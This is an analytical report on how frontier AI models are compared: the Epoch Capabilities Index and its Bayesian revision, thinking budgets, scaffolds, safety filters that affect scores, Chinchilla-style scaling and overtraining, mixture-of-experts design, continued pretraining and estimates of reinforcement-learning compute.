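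Differences in score between models are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If that still held, a model with a 3-point lead could complete tasks about one and a half times as long. But the scale's even spacing depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A different curve could stretch some of the gaps between models while leaving their order much the same.

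Ho and colleagues fit the ECI without data on training compute or release dates. This is the index's most useful feature for studying compute, because it lets an analyst compare ECI scores with compute estimates without circular reasoning, provided the estimates don't themselves come from benchmark scores.

### How well one number describes a model

Epoch AI produced some of the 1,324 scores itself by running benchmarks, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with a consistent setup. It took the rest from outside sources, where different models were often tested on the same benchmark under different conditions. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, and the public index still does.

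A single ability value per model predicts these scores fairly well. The fit explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for images.

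Specialisation like this can decide which of two leading models ranks first. Epoch AI also publishes single-subject indexes on the same scale as the general one. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Adding a few more coding benchmarks to the general index could plausibly have reversed their order.

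The broad ranking has some independent support. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model, without slopes and with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks, to results it assembled from many tests of AI agents. For the 74 models that also had an ECI score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. So the index clearly reflects real differences in how strong models are. But with a correlation of 0.84, many models that are close together in one ranking could be in the opposite order in the other, and comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always involve models that are this close.

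### Intervals and the Bayesian revision

How precise is a score? Epoch AI published 90% intervals for models up to August 2026, and the picture at the top was crowded:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals are about six points wide, and the four scores lie within a point and a half of each other. From late 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, so a six-point interval covers about five months of progress. Some intervals are much wider. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from 140.5 to 157.8, so the model could have been well behind GPT-5 or well ahead of it.

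Two models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily tied. If Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark used to score both models, the error shifts both scores in the same direction and may barely change the difference between them. Readers usually want to know the probability that one model is better than the other, which the old method couldn't provide.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the November 2026 revision as a way to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, weighted by how well they agree with the data, rather than a single best set. An analyst can then check in what share of those sets one model has the higher ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GPT-6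 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds benchmarks and results, because it refits the index to all the data each time. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's breakdown and 169 in the newsletter of November 11. An ECI score without a date is therefore hard to interpret, and a difference between scores from different months may partly reflect a change in the index.

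Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes how the new method handles perfect scores. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the analyst has to count it as slightly lower. The value chosen can change the ability estimate a lot. On the easy benchmark in the example, counting 100% as 99% gives an ability of 186, and counting it as 99.9% gives 209. In a real fit, the model's other results would keep the estimate lower, but leading models now get perfect or nearly perfect scores on many older tests.

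### Thinking budgets

The 72% and 99% cover only uncertainty about the fit. They also depend on the scores used in the fit being comparable, which is doubtful for reasoning models because the same model can score very differently with more or less time to think.

In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, the setting that lets it reason at length before answering. Turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model used on similar questions. Epoch AI roughly estimates that extra training and extra thinking contributed about equally to the improvement between the two models.

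Several pairs of models in the public index show how much such differences affect scores. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The one for long reasoning scored 144.8, and the one for direct answers scored 139.0. Their later training also differed, so thinking time doesn't explain the whole 5.8-point gap. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation per answer, scored between 0.3 and 3 points above the ordinary versions with the same number.

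Epoch AI used to list each score with the reasoning setting that produced it. Its December 2025 table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000, GPT-5 at "high" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". Token budgets and effort levels aren't in the same units, so a reader couldn't tell whether two models had thought for equally long. In 2026, according to Aigazine, Epoch AI began to take each model's best result across all settings. This gives one score per model, which is easier to read, but it favours models that outsiders have tested at many settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be inflated by luck.

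The budgets of the leading models have become very large. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements by Artificial Analysis, whose index ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65. The model generated 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for other models. An average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. The extra tokens presumably account for some of Fable's lead over models that generated a quarter as many.

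### Tools, safeguards and tuning

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model the task, runs its tools and decides when it has finished. Scaffolds matter most for long tasks such as programming, where a model has to read files, run tests and recover from mistakes. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with one standard scaffold for every model. Companies generally build their own scaffolds for their products, and testers often use those. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam, for example, compared GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A standard scaffold may suit one company's model better than another's, but when each model has a different scaffold, the scores reflect the quality of the scaffold as well as the model.

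Safeguards can also distort scores, which is a newer problem. Fable 5 sometimes refuses questions flagged as risky by its filters, or passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, which includes a good deal of biology and chemistry, from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The effect on Agents' Last Exam was milder. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very broad test of expert knowledge, with refusals or diversions in 9% of tasks.

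Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. They can therefore get different scores even though they came from the same training. Testing the model without the extra safeguards is better for studying how training compute relates to capability. It may not be the right choice for other purposes, since the public can't use that version.

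Developers can tune a model towards well-known benchmarks, for instance by training it on similar problems. The index then overstates the model's general capability. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. This helps against selective reporting but doesn't remove the effect of tuning, because a tuned model also does well on independent tests.

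Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks than other developers do. This complicates any study of compute because the models with the most reliable public compute figures, those from DeepSeek and other open-weight developers, may also have the most inflated scores.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

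Testers have three reasonable options. They can give every model the same number of tokens, or the same amount of money, or they can let each model do its best. The choice can change which model wins, as another invented example shows. Model X costs $40 per million output tokens and model Y costs $10:

| Tokens per task | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% for $0.40 | 50% for $0.10 |
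| 40,000 | 68% for $1.60 | 63% for $0.40 |
| 160,000 | 75% for $6.40 | 72% for $1.60 |

X scores higher than Y in every row when both use the same number of tokens. At equal cost, Y scores higher, with 63% against 60% at 40 cents and 72% against 68% at $1.60. X scores higher again when both run at best effort, but it costs four times as much.

In Artificial Analysis's September comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 matched GPT-6 Astra only at more than twice the cost per task. At the same cost as Astra, Fable would have had to use less reasoning and would very probably have fallen behind.

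Models can be compared at equal tokens, at equal cost, or at best effort, and each method has a flaw. Tokens aren't a common unit across companies with different tokenizers and model sizes, and prices can change without any change in the model. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 in a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so the same model would score lower in fast mode when compared at equal cost. Best effort avoids both problems but favors whichever company is willing to offer the largest budget.

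Comparing models at equal cost is probably most useful for buyers. To isolate what training compute contributes, it would be best to compare them at equal computation per answer, which is roughly the number of tokens times twice the active parameters. Outsiders can't do this for closed models because the parameter counts are secret. The practical substitute is to publish each model's score at several budgets, along with the tokens and cost, and check whether the ranking stays the same. Epoch AI's best-effort index instead measures how well each model can do when somebody pays for it.

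### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the public index when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, the closest Google had been to the lead since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In Epoch AI's figures to early August, the best scores from other companies were 157.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 156.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, 154.4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 154.3 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 153.9 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Fable 5 led at that time with 162.5, so these companies were roughly four to seven months behind at the frontier's usual pace.

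Anthropic's AECI gives higher numbers. In the charts that Kaplan published on December 4, as 机器之心 reports them, Claude Opus 5.5 stood at 177.4, between Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. Anthropic built the AECI from the code that Epoch AI uses for the public index, and fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, which makes the two scales hard to compare directly. They agree well on older models and separate on recent ones:

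| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 169.9 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 174.6 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 179.4 | 174 |

The recent differences range from about 5 to 9 points, so subtracting a constant won't convert one index into the other. They could come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, or from a scale that stretches at the top, where few tests are still hard enough to calibrate it. They could also come from unequal test setups, because Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in their public configuration but Claude in an internal one. The internal configuration might have a larger thinking budget, a better scaffold or fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and any of these would favour Claude.

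The two indexes also rank the models differently. Opus 5.5 is one point ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the public index, ahead of Opus 5.5. A change of configuration could easily account for a one-point difference, since extra computation alone has raised the scores of OpenAI's Pro models by as much as three points.

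GPT-6.2 Astra can rank first on a different set of tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, which it chose for their value to users of the most advanced models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. They describe Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. When Hong tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

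All of these scores are for released models. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased, with an AECI of 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model that month, but Anthropic has no AECI score for it.

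## Model size, training tokens and overtraining

By the 6ND rule, doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on with a fixed compute budget. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Larger models have a higher loss because they are trained on too little text, and smaller ones because they lack the capacity to learn from all of their text.

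Two developers can therefore use the same amount of compute and get different losses. A formula from 2022 roughly estimates the difference.

### The loss formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens.

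Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's team had earlier advised spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

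"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice to train smaller models on more tokens by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

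The constants in the paper, however, contradict its own rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts, and found that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The original team confirmed the cause, which was that its fitting program had stopped too early. The re-fitted formula is:

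L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that every interpretation gives a ratio near 20.

### A worked example at 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a developer has 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 took. At 20 tokens per parameter, this pays for a model with 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The developer could instead train a model a quarter of that size on four times as many tokens, or go further still. These are the losses from the re-fitted formula:

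| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Text term | Loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 20 | 0.0498 | 0.0448 | 1.912 | 1 |
| 144 billion | 11.5 trillion | 80 | 0.0634 | 0.0347 | 1.915 | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 23.1 trillion | 320 | 0.0806 | 0.0270 | 1.925 | 2.1 |
| 36 billion | 46.2 trillion | 1,280 | 0.1026 | 0.0209 | 1.941 | 4.5 |
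| 18 billion | 92.4 trillion | 5,120 | 0.1306 | 0.0162 | 1.964 | 12 |

The quarter-size model's loss is only 0.013 higher than the largest model's, but compute lowers loss so slowly that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss of 1.925 with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so half of the smaller model's compute was in effect wasted. The last column gives this penalty for each size.

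Epoch AI reported in 2025 that pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a factor of two is about half a year's growth. If one company overtrains its best model this much and a rival doesn't, overtraining can account for a modest gap between them. Overtraining could account for a tenfold gap in effective compute only if one company's model were almost sixteen times too small.

The factor of two is uncertain because it depends heavily on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and nobody has published a good measurement of that ratio at 10²⁵ FLOP. A second fit, which *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made for a different collection of web text, gives 1.9 for the quarter-size model. The original, faulty constants give only 1.03, because they put the best ratio for this budget at about 76, and 20 and 320 each differ from that by a factor of about four. The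 fixed-budget experiments behind the formula stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits its own data well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates.

Two is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could be too high or too low. A commenter under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites newer work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would mean overtraining takes less extra compute. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text, which would mean it takes more.

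### Why developers overtrain

Developers accept the penalty because a smaller model takes less compute to run. By the re-fitted formula, a model with 104 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would match the loss of the 289-billion-parameter model in the example. Training it would take about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.1 × 10²⁵ more than the larger model. But it would use about 3.7 × 10¹¹ fewer FLOP for every token it processed afterwards, so the savings would equal the extra training compute after about 29 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million daily users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would process that many in about a month.

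Before ChatGPT, developers mostly wanted the most capability for their training compute. Epoch AI attributes the later shift to overtraining to the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which overwhelmed the companies serving the models. Some developers overtrained heavily. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

A small model also answers faster and needs less compute for RL, since RL requires a huge number of long attempts and the compute for each rises with the number of active parameters.

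Another reason to keep reasoning models small is that they may attempt the same question several times. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining is then the best use of the combined budget for training and answering. In such cases the table above overstates the disadvantage of overtraining, since it includes only the loss.

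### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula describes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, for which the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher.

The best ratio of training tokens to active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model rises with the compute it saves over a dense model. As a simplification, suppose that inactive experts allow a mixture with N active parameters to reach the same loss as a dense model with m × N parameters trained on the same text. Training the dense model would take m times the compute. The dense model should have 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 × m × N tokens in total, so the mixture should have 20 × m tokens per active parameter.

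The published experiments that Nesov relies on show the same pattern. The threefold and sixfold savings, at eight and thirty times as many total as active parameters, go with best ratios about three and six times the dense one, or 60 and 120 if the dense ratio is 20. (Nesov's earlier figures of 120 and 240 start from 40.)

Activating only some of a model's parameters for each token can save a lot of compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is dense, with 32.2 billion parameters excluding embeddings. The other is sparse, with 36.2 billion parameters, but activates only 4.7 billion, so its pretraining took about a seventh as much compute. Late in pretraining, the sparse model trailed the dense one by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests, and the finished models are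 within a few points of each other on every benchmark. The sparse model also has a new attention design, which may account for some of its performance. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would miss nearly all of the sevenfold difference.

In small experiments, there seems to be no point at which adding inactive parameters stops helping. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) held the computation per token constant and found the lowest loss at the sparsest setting it tried, with 0.8% of the experts active. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found the same at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, with up to 67 times as many total as active parameters. The limit in their work comes from the hardware. Very sparse models use chips inefficiently because the chips have to hold all the experts in memory and keep sending tokens between them. For a cluster of four B200 servers running for five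 days, the best model was less sparse than the sparsest one they considered and had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that model's.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion total parameters should, in theory, activate 22% of them. DeepSeek-V3 activates 5.5%. The 22% figure appears to conflict with Amazon's result, but both can be right because they hold different things fixed. The 22% figure is for a fixed total size, where activating more parameters uses more compute, while Amazon's result is for fixed compute. A company short of memory faces a different choice from one short of compute.

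### What open-weight developers actually do

Developers who publish their models' sizes and token counts make it possible to see how far they depart from these ratios. The figures for DeepSeek's two 2026 models come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The last two columns follow by arithmetic:

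| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 10,900 | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5,800 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
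| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The ratios differ by a factor of 17, and every one of them is far above the best ratio for its type of model. Most of the variation comes from size. Developers tend to give all their models about the same amount of text, so the small ones end up much more overtrained than the large ones. (K2-Horizon's flagship, the 375B model, took only half as much pretraining compute as the same team's dense 32B model.)

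DeepSeek's Pro model took about four times as much compute as its Flash model. If we apply Nesov's ratios and the penalties from the worked example, overtraining reduced effective compute by a factor of about 1.4 for Pro and 2.6 for Flash, which nearly doubles the gap between them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the penalty could be as high as a factor of nine. These rough numbers suggest that overtraining matters much more in comparisons involving small models than in comparisons between flagships.

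The supply of text also limits how far anyone can overtrain a very large model. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a mixture of experts with a best ratio of 60 would need 32 trillion tokens just to be compute-optimal, which is about as much text as DeepSeek used. Overtraining it would require more text, more passes over the same text, or artificial text. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of artificial text, and Nesov thinks four or five passes over the same data are plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more text than the open-weight developers, but a flagship at 10²⁶ FLOP still probably can't be as overtrained as the small models in the table.

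### Continued pretraining

A developer can make a new release by training a model it has already pretrained on more text, instead of starting from scratch. This is called continued pretraining. The new release has the same size as the earlier one but more training tokens per parameter.

The developer of the 144-billion-parameter model in the worked example might have first trained it at 20 tokens per parameter, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and released it. Later the developer might have quadrupled the number of tokens, bringing the total compute to 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival that used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a new model of the best size for that much compute would get a slightly lower loss, equivalent to using 1.2 times as much compute. The two models would then differ in loss even though the companies used the same amount of compute and equally good methods.

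Continuing training was still a sensible choice. It took 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of new compute, while a fresh run would have needed 8.1 × 10²⁴ to reach the same loss. The developer also kept a model that needed half as much compute to run. The advantage disappears if training continues for too long. The 72-billion-parameter model in the table, which is about the size of Chinchilla, was trained on sixteen times the optimal number of tokens for its size.

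*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that Cursor's coding model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot, and that Cursor continued its pretraining mostly on code. The loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor also found that continued pretraining improved results after RL. Composer 2's total training compute includes the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Counting only Cursor's compute would make its methods look far more efficient than they were.

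The evidence for closed models is indirect. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov infers from published loss figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining between releases. If so, only some of their releases would be compute-optimal, while later ones would be overtrained and the first ones possibly undertrained. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, and that GPT-4o's base model later became o3 and then GPT-5.1. Neither company has confirmed this. If Nesov is right, a comparison between two companies' current models partly depends on where each company is in its pretraining cycle.

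Continued pretraining can also change the training text, which makes losses from before and after the change incomparable. The K2-Horizon team switched its flagship to a new mixture of text after 7 trillion tokens. The training loss was 0.88 just before the switch, rose to 1.10 on the new mixture, and had fallen only to 0.98 by the end, 8 trillion tokens later. The model had presumably still improved, and the loss was higher because the new text was harder to predict.

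### What size adds beyond the loss

This section has so far treated models with the same loss as equally good, whatever their size, but that may be wrong for knowledge of facts. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to use its parameters to store facts it can't work out, such as the year a particular museum opened.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured factual knowledge with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of total parameters, which explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did. Newer models answered no more questions correctly than older models of the same size, although models have become much better at reasoning for their size. If Li is right, better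 methods can make up for having fewer parameters in reasoning, but not in factual recall.

DeepSeek's base models, before RL, partly fit this picture:

| Test | V3.2 (671 billion total) | V4-Flash (284 billion total) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
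| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

V4-Pro scores far above V4-Flash on factual tests but close to it on most reasoning tests. However, some of the reasoning tests are nearly saturated, which hides differences, and the gap on MATH is seven points. V4-Pro also had four times the compute, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a lower loss.

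V3.2 fits less well, because it has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash yet does worse on both tests of facts. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's advantage to better data and training, along with changes to the architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives further evidence that size alone doesn't determine knowledge. It reports that its model activates at most 16 billion parameters per token but has knowledge comparable to that of V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. Li's rule is about total parameters and can be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so a few exceptions don't refute it. They do suggest that the choice of training text can make up for a good deal of missing size.

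For reasoning, computation per token seems to matter more than the number of stored parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models that activate different numbers of experts for each token. Models with more active experts reasoned better, even at the same pretraining loss. Extra inactive experts helped with memorisation, but reasoning suffered when a model had too few training tokens per parameter.

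This advantage should be greatest when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Each token gets one pass through the network's layers, of which V4-Flash has 43 and V4-Pro has 61. A smaller model can make up for shorter passes by taking more of them, but only if it can write at length before answering. This argument is based on how the networks work, and the DeepSeek scores don't test it. It suggests that a large thinking budget narrows the gap between small and large models on reasoning, though it can't supply facts that the small model never stored.

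## Reinforcement learning compute and reasoning ability

Models learn to use a large thinking budget well mostly during reinforcement learning (RL). Outsiders find RL compute harder to estimate than pretraining compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have scaled up RL compute at different times.

### Where the operations go

In each step of RL, the model writes many attempts at each problem in a batch, and a grader scores them. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a simple program that compares answers or runs tests, but for an essay it may have to be another large model. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

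The 6ND rule doesn't fit this process. Its six operations per active parameter cover only the forward and backward passes of an update. In RL, the model also has to write the token in the first place, which takes another two. If the update uses every token once, then:

RL compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

The multiplier of 8 depends on the training procedure. If a developer discards half of the attempts before the update, for example because the model always solves those problems and has little left to learn from them, the multiplier falls to 5 per generated token. If the developer instead uses each attempt for two updates, the multiplier rises to 14. A grader as large as the model adds 2 more. An outsider who knew the number of tokens but not the procedure could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of nearly three.

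Chip time is also hard to convert into FLOP. While a model generates text, the chips spend much of their time rereading its weights from memory, so the usual assumption of 30–50% utilisation may not hold. For example, Nvidia reported that RL for its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100 hours, with the attempts generated in FP8 and the updates done in BF16. Epoch AI estimated this at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, using the 16-bit peak speed and 30% utilisation, but warned that utilisation in RL could be different. At 15% utilisation, the estimate would be half as large.

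The boundary of the RL stage isn't always clear. Developers often fine-tune a model on written examples of good reasoning before RL begins, and those examples may account for much of the improvement in reasoning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would tempt developers to move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage.

### The sizes outsiders can estimate

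In 2025, Epoch AI collected estimates for three reasoning models with published training details:

| Model | RL compute | Compared with the base model's pretraining | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | 90 steps of 512 attempts, at an assumed 10,000 tokens each |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | about 0.4% | published chip hours and an assumed utilisation |
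| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% | an estimated 2 trillion generated tokens |

The R1 figure is an estimate from outside DeepSeek. It agrees with the rule above, since 8 × 37 billion active parameters × 2 trillion tokens is 5.9 × 10²³. At the rental prices of the time, this much RL would have cost about $1 million.

The largest of these RL stages was 15,000 times the size of the smallest, yet all three models had impressive benchmark scores, and Nvidia's scored about as well as R1. Before their smaller RL stages, Nvidia and Microsoft fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger models. Nvidia used R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. So a good score on reasoning tests isn't evidence that a developer used much compute for RL.

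Outsiders have a ratio for the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, but no absolute figures. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain which kind of training compute they meant. Epoch AI thinks it was RL compute alone, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total compute could hardly have solved any competition problems.

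Because o1 and R1 had very similar scores, Epoch AI treats R1's RL compute as a reasonable first guess for o1's. That would put o3's RL compute at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or between 3% and 16% of GPT-4o's training compute, depending on which of the two GPT-4o estimates is used. The guess may well be too low, since o1 cost much more to run than R1 and was probably a larger model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thought RL spending was still small. In January 2025, he wrote that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI calculates from DeepSeek-V3's costs that this much money would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP.

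### Why the growth had to slow

In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous scaling law for RL, so it relied on developers' charts. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores rising by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in RL compute, and DeepSeek's chart for R1 has a similar shape. All these charts concern mathematics or code.

If each equal gain takes ten times the compute, then early gains are cheap and later ones are very expensive. Suppose a developer has already spent 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining:

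| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP | |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 82% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 450% |

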